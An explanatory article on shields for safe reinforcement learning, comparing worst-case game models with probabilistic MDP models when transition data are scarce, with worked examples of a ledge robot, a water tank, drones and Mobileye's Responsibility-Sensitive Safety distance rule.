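# Worst-case and probabilistic environment models for keeping an agent safe when transition data are scarce

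## The agent, the environment model and the shield

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Researchers have used the method to play Go, fly drones in simulation and control robots. Its drawback is that the agent has to make mistakes to learn from them, which is a problem where mistakes are harmful.

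A designer can prevent the worst mistakes by working out in advance which actions might lead to harm and blocking them. This requires a model of the environment, which describes what can happen after each action. A Markov decision process (MDP) attaches a probability to every outcome. A worst-case model leaves out the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent who may pick any possible outcome. Probabilities usually have to come from data, and data on rare accidents are scarce. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this shortage as one reason to use the worst-case model. However, an agent that guards against every possible outcome may be able to do very little.

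Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. It can take a safe road of 40 steps or a ledge of 10 steps. On each step along the ledge, it has a 0.001 probability of slipping, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, and any slip makes it fall. The designer does not know this probability but will tolerate at most a 5% probability of falling per crossing, which is the risk limit.

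### States, actions and policies

At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state. This move is called a transition. For the robot, a state is its position: the depot, a point on the road or the ledge, the customer's door, or the ground below the ledge.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, assign to the environment whatever the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors and sensors. The agent only issues the command to go forward, so a slip counts as a move of the environment even when a worn wheel causes it.

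A state must also contain everything about the past that affects the future. This is the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto treat as a requirement on the designer's description of the state. If wet wheels made slips more likely, position alone would not be enough, and the designer would have to split each position on the ledge into two states, one for wet wheels and one for dry.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can pick a single action or, more generally, assign a probability to each action. Training changes the policy, and during training the agent often deliberately departs from it to find out what other actions do. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme in which the agent takes a random action with a set probability, and otherwise takes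 the action that seems best from what it has learned so far. The scheme does not prevent the random action from being harmful.

The designer marks some states as unsafe. A run, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions from the start, is safe if it never enters a marked state. In the example, only the ground below the ledge is marked. Requirements that span several steps can be expressed the same way if the designer adds information to the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The designer can add the time since the last switch to the state, then mark as unsafe any state in which the valve moved too early. This scheme doesn't cover requirements that something good eventually happen. A robot that never leaves the depot is safe,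 so delivering the parcel has to be encouraged through the reward.

The reward could in principle also handle safety through a penalty for falling, but the agent may still find the risk worth taking, and it has to fall before it can learn from the penalty. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested a case similar to the ledge in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to cross a grid beside a pool of lava, on tiles where it slid sideways with probability 0.1. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. With only the penalty as protection, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

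### The Markov decision process

An MDP has four parts: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a starting state s₀, and a transition function T. For each state s, action a and next state s′, the number T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. For any fixed s and a, these numbers add up to 1 over all next states:

Σ T(s, a, s′) = 1, summing over s′ in S.

On the ledge, going forward from the fourth position leads to the fifth with probability 0.999 and to the ground with probability 0.001. On the road, going forward leads to the next point with probability 1. In reinforcement learning, an MDP also includes rewards, but whether an action is safe does not depend on them.

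The probabilities can represent many sources of uncertainty at once, including weather, faulty equipment and other agents. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. When the drone is in cell 3A and the agent commands "north", it reaches 3B, the cell to the north, with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind carries it to 4B, the cell to the north-east. Somebody has to supply p, along with a great many other probabilities if the drone flies over a whole city where the wind differs between cells.

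### The worst-case model

Without its numbers, an MDP becomes a transition graph: for each state and action, the list of next states that are possible. Brorholt and colleagues write the list as

T_U(s, a) = {s′ in S : T(s, a, s′) > 0}

and call the resulting model an "unknown MDP". (Usage varies. The transition graphs in Sutton and Barto's textbook still carry probabilities on their arrows.) A ledge where the robot slips once in a thousand steps and a ledge where it slips on every other step have the same graph. An outcome drops off the list only if its probability is exactly zero.

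A designer needs to know much less to specify the graph than to specify the MDP. Anyone who looks at the ledge can see that a step ends either further along or at the bottom, but not that slips happen once in a thousand steps. Brorholt and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows the graph, which they consider much more realistic than knowing the exact probabilities. This assumption is easy to accept for a ledge but less obviously right for a busy street, where many things can happen next and a designer may well overlook some of them.

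In the worst-case model, a second player, the environment, decides which of the possible outcomes in the graph occurs. In each round, the agent picks an action, then the environment player picks one next state from the list for that action. After the command "north" from cell 3A, the environment player can move the drone to 3B or 4B. After every "forward" on the ledge, it can make the robot advance or fall. It may choose the fall on any step, however rare falls are. But it can only choose listed outcomes, so it cannot make the robot fall off the road.

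This opponent is a device for calculation, since the real environment, such as wind or a slippery ledge, has no aims. If the agent can stay safe when the opponent always picks the most harmful possible outcome, it can stay safe against any sequence of outcomes on the graph, so the designer does not need to know how likely each sequence is.

Researchers call the worst-case model deterministic. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) defines a deterministic game as one where each combination of a state s, an action a of one player and an action b of the other leads to a single next state with probability 1. The agent still cannot foresee the result of its action, because it does not know b when it chooses a. In an MDP, chance replaces the second player's choice of b, which is why game theorists describe an MDP as a game for one and a half players.

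*Discounting in Games across Time Scales* (2010) presents both models as special cases of one kind of graph, in which some states belong to player 1, some to player 2 and the rest to chance. A graph with no chance states is a deterministic two-player game, and a graph in which only one player has states is an MDP. A designer can also use all three kinds of state, for instance to model wind as random and a rival drone as an opponent. Pranger and Könighofer provide software that computes shields for such mixed models.

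Papers differ on whether the agent or the environment moves first. In the game defined by Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment starts each round by determining what the agent observes, and the agent then acts. The order makes little difference, because the environment's opening move reveals where the agent's previous action led. The agent still chooses each action before the outcome is settled.

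### The shield

A shield allows only actions that are safe under a model. Formally, it is a function that assigns each state a set of allowed actions. With a worst-case model, an action is safe if the agent can avoid unsafe states from then on, whatever the environment player does. With an MDP, an action is safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps can stay below the risk limit. In both cases, the shield has to account for what can happen well beyond the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. For the parcel robot, the important decision is at the depot, where the shield allows either both routes or only the road.

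Designers can put the shield in either of two places. In pre-shielding, the shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of the actions allowed in the current state to pick from. Several widely used learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that a pre-shield is simple to install with these versions. Installing one can be difficult with other algorithms.

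In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield then checks the chosen action. The shield leaves an allowed action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with an allowed one. The replacement may be a fixed emergency action, such as braking, or the allowed action that the agent ranks highest. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

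Post-shielding complicates learning. If the agent selects the ledge but the shield sends the robot along the road, the reward comes from taking the road, and an agent that credits it to the ledge learns something false. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss two ways to treat the rejected action. The agent can record a penalty for it or give it the same reward as its replacement. Under either rule, the trained policy may still select unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

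The shield's placement does not affect which actions count as safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* how to convert either kind of shield into the other. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged become the list of choices that a pre-shield allows, and adding a rule for replacing forbidden choices turns a pre-shield into a post-shield. How much freedom the agent keeps depends on the shield's environment model and the level of risk the designer accepts.

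That model can be much smaller than the environment the agent learns in, because it needs only the features relevant to safety. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues mention that a designer may be able to leave out temperature and the goal's location.

### What the guarantee depends on

Shields are attractive because they come with a mathematical proof, but the proof applies only to the model. Heck and colleagues describe shielded decisions as safe "within the assumed model". If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. A shield also cannot correct a camera system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

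Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into their calculation. They obtain a shield by solving a game, which the agent wins automatically as soon as the environment does something that the model excludes. Some such rule is necessary, because no action would be safe if anything could happen next. However, the rule also means that the shield contains no precautions for events outside the model. They therefore require a conservative model, which must include all behaviour that occurs in reality but may also include behaviour that never does. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) has a similar condition, guaranteeing safety only for environments that it calls "compatible".

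*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a shield losing its guarantee when an assumption about the environment fails. A controller runs a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The model assumes for simplicity that high water and methane never occur together. Under that assumption, a safe action always exists. If they do occur together, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

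*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that applies shields to a driving simulator, reports the same gap and calls reliance on a predefined model a fundamental limitation. Its conservative model matched the simulator most of the time, which was enough to enforce the safety rules in the experiments. This result is encouraging, but real roads are less orderly than a simulator, and the model had to be retuned for each application.

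A missing outcome can undermine both kinds of model, but a wrong probability can harm only the MDP. If the road has a loose slab that the designer never noticed, a shield will send the robot over it whether or not its model contains probabilities. If the designer sets the chance of a slip far too low, the MDP may lead the shield to open a ledge that should stay closed. If the designer sets it far too high, the shield may close a ledge that is acceptable. The worst-case model avoids these errors because it contains no probabilities, but for the same reason it cannot take into account that the robot hardly ever slips.

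## Reasons to treat the environment as an opponent

There are five common reasons to prefer the worst-case model to a Markov decision process: the designer has too few data to estimate the probabilities, the environment contains a real opponent, some harm must never occur, conditions may change or failures may coincide, and the worst case is easier to compute. Collecting more data of the same kind removes only the first reason.

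### Too few data

A designer who is short of data, the case that Könighofer and colleagues have in mind, could still use the observed frequency of each outcome as its probability. However, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that statistical errors in such point estimates undermine the shield's guarantee. In their experiments, shields built on point estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement. On the ledge, for example, a designer who watches the robot take 100 steps has a 90% chance of seeing no slip. The observed frequency is then zero, and a shield that relied on it would treat the ledge as no more dangerous than the road.

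In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A mathematician can calculate the chance of throwing a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer cannot calculate the chance that a building will burn, but can estimate it by counting fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases, and has to rely on judgement.

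The ledge resembles the insured buildings. Each step is much like the next, so the designer could learn the slip rate by recording enough steps. Other hazards are more like the factory. A delivery drone may meet a street parade or a toppled crane only once, and waiting for more data may not help much. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, since no two buildings are quite alike and hardly any decision is wholly unique.

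The statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose without knowing the odds. Let r(F, δ) be the expected loss from following decision rule δ when F is the true probability distribution. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered the rule that makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be:

choose δ to minimise max r(F, δ), taking the maximum over every F that might be true.

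This is the minimax rule. Applied to gains instead of losses, it maximises the smallest gain and goes by the name maximin.

Suppose a fall is as bad as walking 600 steps. The road always takes 40 steps. If q is the probability of falling during a crossing, the ledge is equivalent to 10 + 600q steps on average, counting all 10 steps even when the robot falls partway. The ledge is therefore better on average whenever q is below 5%, which is also the designer's risk limit. A designer who knows nothing about q has to allow for q = 1, where the ledge is equivalent to 610 steps, so the minimax rule selects the road.

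Wald admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the loss, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know the true distribution. The environment in a worst-case shield's model is a stronger opponent, because it picks every outcome, whereas Nature in Wald's game picks the probabilities once.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would answer that the designer always has probabilities to work with. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) describes the Bayesian approach as the view that people should express uncertainty as probabilities. The designer states how likely each value of the slip probability is before seeing any data, then updates this prior with each observation and takes the route with the lower expected loss.

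Knight and Wald both partly support this reply. In Knight's example, someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the two colours were equally likely. He also thought that, in a truly isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether a person can measure the uncertainty. Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax decision is also the best Bayesian decision for a particular prior, which he called the least favourable. In the ledge example, certainty that the robot will fall is a least favourable prior. A Bayesian can therefore describe the cautious designer as an extreme pessimist and ask what justifies the pessimism.

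A Bayesian designer has to choose a prior, and when data are scarce that choice decides the result. Suppose two designers have each watched 100 steps without a slip. The first began by treating every slip probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and now puts the risk of a crossing at about 9%. The second began as if a similar ledge had already produced one slip in 1,000 steps, and puts the risk at about 1%. With the same evidence, the first closes the ledge and the second opens it. Gilboa argues that rationality does not require people to be Bayesians. If he is right, a designer who has no basis for a prior can decline to invent one without being irrational.

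This defence of the worst case weakens as observations come in, because the two designers' estimates move closer together and the prior matters less. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rely on the same tendency, since the range of probabilities they compute from sampled transitions narrows towards the true values as the sample grows. Brorholt and colleagues likewise use a shield that may be conservative at first and adapts as its estimates become more precise. A designer who assumes the worst case only because the odds are unknown should therefore plan to drop that assumption as data accumulate.

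### An opponent that adapts

Past frequencies are weak evidence of what someone will do next if they can change tactics. Suppose a rival drone has turned left in 95 of 100 encounters. If its operator wants a collision and notices that the delivery drone now relies on the left turn, the operator will turn right, and recording another thousand encounters beforehand would not help the delivery drone predict this.

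Könighofer and colleagues tested this case on a simulated grid, where a learning agent steered a delivery drone around buildings and a second drone. They built the shield on the assumption that the second drone was trying to collide, so the safety guarantee held whatever that drone did. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule. It also learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because it did not have to learn how to avoid the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, so in this experiment the worst-case assumption reduced performance little, if at all. That result depends on the drone having room to get out of the way. The researchers note that a real drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly.

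This reason applies only to the parts of the environment that have their own aims, so it does not justify treating the wind as an opponent. A real opponent also makes the transition graph harder to get right, because a hostile operator will look for moves the designer left out.

### Harm that must never occur

According to Könighofer and colleagues, some safety-critical uses may require absolute guarantees. If a harm must never happen, its probability is irrelevant, and whether the agent can guarantee that it never happens depends only on the transition graph.

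The requirement becomes more pressing the longer an agent operates, because small risks add up. Each crossing of the ledge carries a risk of about 1%, well below the 5% limit, but the chance of at least one fall is about even over 70 crossings and almost certain over 1,000. More generally, an event with the same small probability at every step will eventually happen with probability one. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a probabilistic shield with an unlimited horizon would be almost as conservative as a worst-case shield. Designers therefore often measure risk over a limited number of steps, such as one mission or one battery charge. This makes sense for a single mission, but it can mislead an operator who starts a new mission as soon as the last one ends.

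This reason is weak where the requirement is impossible to meet, as it may be. If no action is safe, no shield exists, and the practical remedy is to require something weaker than "never". Wald suggested that where some errors cause deaths and others only lose money, it may be desirable to bound the probability of the worse kind. A probabilistic shield's risk limit is such a bound. Whether the limit should be zero or one in a million depends on how bad the harm is and what people will accept, and the designer cannot learn either from transition data.

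### Changed conditions and joint failures

Data describe the conditions under which someone collected them. Knight pointed out that confidence in past proportions always rests on a judgement that they will hold in future. If the designer measured slips on the ledge in summer and the robot works there in winter, thousands of recorded steps give a very precise estimate of the summer slip rate, which may be wrong for winter.

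Agents often face this problem when they move from a simulator to the real world, where friction or weight may differ. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) prepared for it by training a "guide" agent in simulation while disturbing its actions. Some disturbances were random, and others were chosen by an adversary to maximize the guide's safety cost. The guide then supervised a new agent in the changed environment, taking over once that agent had incurred a safety cost. Guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower costs in the worst environments, and some achieved a completely safe transfer.

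The adversary in these experiments controlled only a share of each action, so it was much weaker than the environment player in a worst-case model. The researchers' proof also assumes a bound on how much the possible new environments differ from one another. This suggests that a designer who can bound the change does not need the full worst case. The frequency of change also matters. After a single change, the designer can start collecting again and faces an ordinary shortage of data, but the records keep going out of date if conditions keep changing.

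Another problem is that a model may treat failures as independent when they share a cause. Suppose two sensors each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in a million, but if ice disables both, they may fail together on as many as one flight in 1,000. Separate records for each sensor would never be enough to tell these cases apart, however long they ran, and an MDP that multiplied the two rates could understate the probability of both failing by a factor of 1,000.

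A worst-case model needs no assumption about whether two failures are independent, because the environment player can choose both at once. The designer still has to include the joint failure in the graph. The designer of the mine pump left out the case where high water and methane occur together.

Probabilistic models can handle shared causes too. The designer can add ice to the state or use a robust MDP, which replaces each exact probability with a set of possible values and assumes the worst of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes sets that link the unknown probabilities, for instance by requiring one to be twice another. Such links can represent a common cause, but the designer has to know that the cause exists.

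### Cheaper computation

When the agent can observe the whole state, a worst-case shield takes only somewhat less computation than a probabilistic one. The computation for a worst-case shield grows in proportion to the size of the graph, whereas for a probabilistic shield it also grows with the horizon. This difference would rarely be enough to justify choosing the worst-case model.

The gap widens when the agent sees only part of the state, as when fog hides other aircraft. Probabilistic models of such settings are called partially observable MDPs, or POMDPs. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding a policy for them is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Some safety questions depend only on which transitions are possible, such as whether the agent can reach its goal with probability one while avoiding every unsafe state. According to *Safe Reinforcement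 Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, answering these questions can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But methods based on satisfiability solvers, programs that search for a way to meet a long list of logical conditions, work well on them in practice. This advantage does not depend on how much data the designer has.

### Rare and likely events treated alike

The main objection to the worst-case model is that it gives an event that happens once in a million flights the same weight as one that happens on every other flight. Könighofer and colleagues accept that this may be overly conservative. Their example is the failure of a sensor or an actuator (a part that carries out commands), which is rare but can be catastrophic.

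A model of a car in which the distance sensor never fails is too optimistic, because the shield will do nothing when the sensor reports a clear road in front of a wall. If the designer adds the failure to the graph, the environment player can choose it at every step, so the shield has to keep the car safe even if the sensor always fails. If the car has no other way to detect obstacles, the shield can hardly let it move. Zubia and colleagues observe that doing nothing is safe in many environments but teaches an agent nothing about its task. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assuming that the sensor fails with some probability and keeping the resulting probability of reaching an unsafe state low.

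How much the objection matters depends on why the designer chose the worst case. If an attacker can jam the sensor at will, its average failure rate is irrelevant, and planning for repeated failure may be right. If the harm must never occur, the objection is to the strictness of that requirement. The objection is strongest when the designer chose the worst case only for lack of data. Each month of normal operation adds evidence that the sensor seldom fails, and a worst-case model cannot use that evidence.

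The middle course, however, requires a failure rate. A manufacturer can estimate one for a mass-produced sensor by testing thousands of nearly identical units and counting the failures, much as Knight's insurer counts fires. But when a hazard is specific to one ledge or one street, the designer has to wait for events that rarely happen.

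## Building a worst-case model and its shield

Computing a worst-case shield requires only the transition graph, not failure rates. The calculation is short, and a person can do it by hand for a small model.

### Solving the safety game

The graph gives the set T_U(s, a) of possible next states for each state s and action a. The designer marks the unsafe states, then marks any other state in which every action has at least one marked outcome, because the environment player can force a move from there into the marked set whatever the agent does. More states may then meet this condition, so the designer repeats the search until a pass over the whole graph marks no new states.

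Let B be the set of unsafe states and Dₖ the set of marked states after k passes. Then

D₀ = B

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, some s′ in T_U(s, a) is in Dₖ}.

The search stops at a fixed point, where Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ. The unmarked states form the winning region W, which is the largest set of states that satisfies

W = {s not in B : for some action a, every s′ in T_U(s, a) is in W}.

W has to be the largest solution because the empty set also satisfies the equation. In each state of W, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

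In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cells 5A and 5B hold buildings. From cell 4A, the wind can carry the drone into 5B whether the agent commands north or east, so the first pass marks 4A. The second and third passes mark cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

An unmarked state has at least one action with only unmarked outcomes, since otherwise the search would have marked it. So an agent that starts in the winning region and takes only such actions stays there forever. From a state marked in pass k, the environment player can force the run into an unsafe state within k steps.

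The search ends because every pass except the last marks at least one new state and the number of states is finite. To avoid the slow process of scanning the whole graph on every pass, a program works backwards from each newly marked state. It follows the transitions that lead into that state and crosses off the actions they belong to. When a state has no actions left, the program marks it. The program examines each transition only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

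For the parcel robot, the only unsafe state is the ground below the ledge. Suppose a robot on the ledge can step forward or back, and either step may end in a fall. The first pass marks all nine positions between the depot and the customer's door, and the second pass adds nothing. The depot stays unmarked because the road is open and no step on it can lead to a fall. The shield therefore forbids the first step onto the ledge and leaves only the road.

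If the robot could also stand still on the ledge without risk, the ledge positions would count as safe. The shield would still block every step along the ledge, however rarely the robot slips.

### The water tank

The hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how the method accounts for several steps ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open and nothing when closed. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. After every switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer knows these ranges but not how the flows vary within them, so the environment player chooses the flows.

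Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds, during which the level can rise by up to 2 litres a second, or 6 litres in total. Levels in the model are whole litres and the highest safe level is 99, so the agent can safely open the valve only at 93 litres or below. Closing the valve commits the agent to a possible loss of 3 litres, so an open valve has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4.

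The algorithm finds the limit of 93 litres without anyone doing this sum. Each state of the game combines the water level, the valve's setting and the time since the last switch. The first pass marks a tank at 98 litres whose valve must stay open for one more second, because it may reach 100. The second pass marks a tank at 96 litres whose valve must stay open for two more seconds. Opening a closed valve at 94 litres can lead to that state one second later, so the shield forbids it. The tank at 94 litres with its valve closed remains unmarked, since the agent can leave the valve shut.

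An overflow from 94 litres requires three seconds of full inflow with no outflow. This may be rare, but the ranges allow it.

The game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second. They then trained agents to save energy, without telling them how the heater's consumption depended on the water level. Agents with and without the shield both found an optimal policy, but those with the shield found one significantly faster.

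### Moving opponents and larger models

The same method covers a moving opponent if the state includes the opponent's position. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with two drones, treating the second drone as the environment player. The shield gave the delivery drone a list of moves after which it could always escape, and the shielded drone never violated the safety rule. The delivery drone was rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for each safety violation, with a small penalty for each step.

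Alshiekh and colleagues found that the model can be very coarse. They trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a shield based only on which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. Computing this shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

Some models have to be larger. On a grid with 100 free cells, one drone has 100 possible positions, two drones have 10,000 joint positions and three have a million. Because the graph grows this fast with each added drone, an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the graph's size can still be too slow. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

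### Why a zero risk limit needs no probabilities

Even if the designer knows the probabilities, they make no difference when the risk limit is zero and the horizon is unlimited. In a finite MDP, the agent can stay safe with probability 1 from exactly the states in the winning region of the game on the MDP's graph.

In one half of the proof, the agent starts in the winning region. It can keep choosing actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the region. Any other outcome has probability zero, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is zero.

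The other half starts from a state outside the region, one that the search marked in some pass k. Let p be the smallest non-zero transition probability in the MDP. Whatever action the agent takes, it moves with probability at least p to a state marked in an earlier pass. After at most k such moves in a row, the agent is in an unsafe state. Under every policy, the probability of becoming unsafe within k steps is therefore at least pᵏ, which is positive even if tiny.

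Alshiekh and colleagues proved that for any action their shield blocks, there is an MDP that fits both the graph and everything observed so far, and where the action leads to a violation with non-zero probability whatever the agent does afterwards. They construct this MDP by making all possible outcomes equally likely. The action may be harmless in the real environment if the graph contains outcomes that never occur there. But a designer who knows only the graph cannot rule out the harmful MDP, so a shield with a zero risk limit has to block the action.

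The equivalence no longer holds once the designer accepts some risk, because a ledge with an acceptable risk and a deadly one can have the same transition graph.

It also fails for goals the agent has to reach. Suppose each push has a one-in-ten chance of opening a jammed door. A robot that keeps pushing gets through with probability 1, but in the game the environment player can keep the door shut forever.

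Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that if the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, the graph must contain every real transition but may also contain some that never occur. If the agent also has to reach a goal with probability 1, they assume that the graph is exact. With an extra transition, the shield might let the robot rely on a door that never opens.

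These results also cover agents that see only part of the state. The shield then tracks the set of states the agent might be in, using only the graph, and allows an action only if the agent would be safe in every state in that set. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the calculation can become far larger.

### Outcomes missing from the graph

Since a missing outcome can void the guarantee, the designer has to be sure that every transition left off the graph is impossible. No finite number of observations can prove this, although a single observation is enough to prove that a transition is possible.

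Data become more useful if the designer assumes a minimum probability for every real transition. If a transition has a probability of at least p each time the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, the chance of missing it in n independent tries is at most

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the chance of never seeing it falls below 5% after 299 tries of its action in its starting state. If the graph has 1,000 transitions, each with a probability of at least 0.01, then 986 tries of each action in each state are enough for a 95% chance of seeing all of them.

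If the assumed minimum probability is too high, the graph can miss a dangerous transition. The slip probability on the ledge is 0.001, a tenth of the assumed minimum of 0.01. A designer who watched 299 steps there would have a 74% chance of seeing no slip and leaving the fall off the graph. Lowering the minimum to 0.001 would raise the number of steps needed from 299 to 2,995.

Data cannot confirm the minimum either, because the sample will probably miss any transition rarer than the minimum. The designer has to justify it from knowledge of the environment. A shield can also add transitions to its graph as it observes them during operation, but on the ledge the agent would have to fall before the shield could add the transition that leads to the fall.

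Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, raise the same problem for road tests. They prove that if an accident has a small probability p on each trial, the probability of seeing no accidents in 1/p trials is at least 13%. A test of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish a car that sometimes causes accidents from one that never does.

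"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours and assumes that people will accept self-driving cars only if theirs is one per billion. Testing for this would take about 30 billion miles and would have to be repeated after any change to the driving software. The paper proposes relying instead on a model of what other road users may do.

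### Bounds on disturbances

Quantities such as speed and water flow can take any value in a range, so the designer sets bounds on them instead of listing outcomes. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, describe such systems with the equation

x(k + 1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + v(k).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the action, f gives the normal response and v(k) is a random disturbance no larger than a fixed bound. The designer can divide the range of states into cells to get a finite graph. The possible outcomes of an action are all the cells the system could reach from any point in the current cell under any permitted disturbance.

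The bound on disturbances is essential if the agent has to stay safe forever. Reed and Lahijanian point out that with unbounded disturbances, the probability of remaining inside a bounded region forever is zero. Many standard noise models, including the bell curve, are unbounded. A designer who uses one has to cut it off to build a worst-case shield, and the guarantee does not cover disturbances beyond the cutoff.

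The shield can fail if the designer sets the wrong bound. Suppose the designer assumes that the tank's inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second, but it sometimes reaches 3. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, the tank gains up to 9 litres in three seconds, and the water can overflow.

Suppose a designer who knows little about the supply pipe allows for an inflow of up to 33 litres a second. The tank could gain 99 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve might cause an overflow even with a single litre in the tank. Keeping the valve closed might let the tank run dry. The search marks every state, so no shield exists. With a bound of 32 litres a second, a shield exists, but it lets the agent open the valve only when the tank is almost empty.

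Reed and Lahijanian criticise worst-case shields because they may leave the agent with no safe action. For the tank, measuring the supply pipe would give the needed bound, but bounds on human behaviour are harder to find.

### Judging what other drivers may do

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot rule out a crash, because any nearby car could swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car required to avoid all such situations would never leave the parking lot. A worst-case game in which other cars can do anything physically possible therefore has no useful solution.

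Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which limits the opponent to behaviour that a careful driver would reasonably allow for. RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It is meant to keep the car from ever causing an accident, although other drivers may still hit it.

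The simplest RSS rule concerns the distance to the car in front. In the worst case that the rule considers, the front car brakes as hard as the model permits. The rear car keeps accelerating until its driver or computer responds, then brakes with the minimum force that the rule requires. The safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while responding and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

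Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car may need 81.5 metres to stop and the front car needs at least 25, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse. The proof resembles the argument for the winning region, where the agent always has a next action that keeps it safe. If all road users kept to the assumptions and responded as RSS requires, there would be no accidents.

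RSS also avoids the rapid growth in joint positions that makes games with several drones large. The car works out its response to each nearby car separately, then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. RSS is deliberately defined so that these responses never conflict. They could conflict if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at once.

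The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed limit B. If the designer sets B at 5, the safe distance in the example shrinks to 41.5 metres. But if the front car brakes at 8, it stops after 25 metres, which leaves the rear car 66.5 metres when it may need 81.5. If the designer sets no limit, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe distance grows to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such a rule would not allow traffic to flow normally.

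The rear car cannot measure how strong the brakes of the car ahead are, so somebody has to choose B by judgement. The researchers want regulators to choose it, with different values for wet or icy roads. They argue that setting these values means deciding what drivers may assume about one another.

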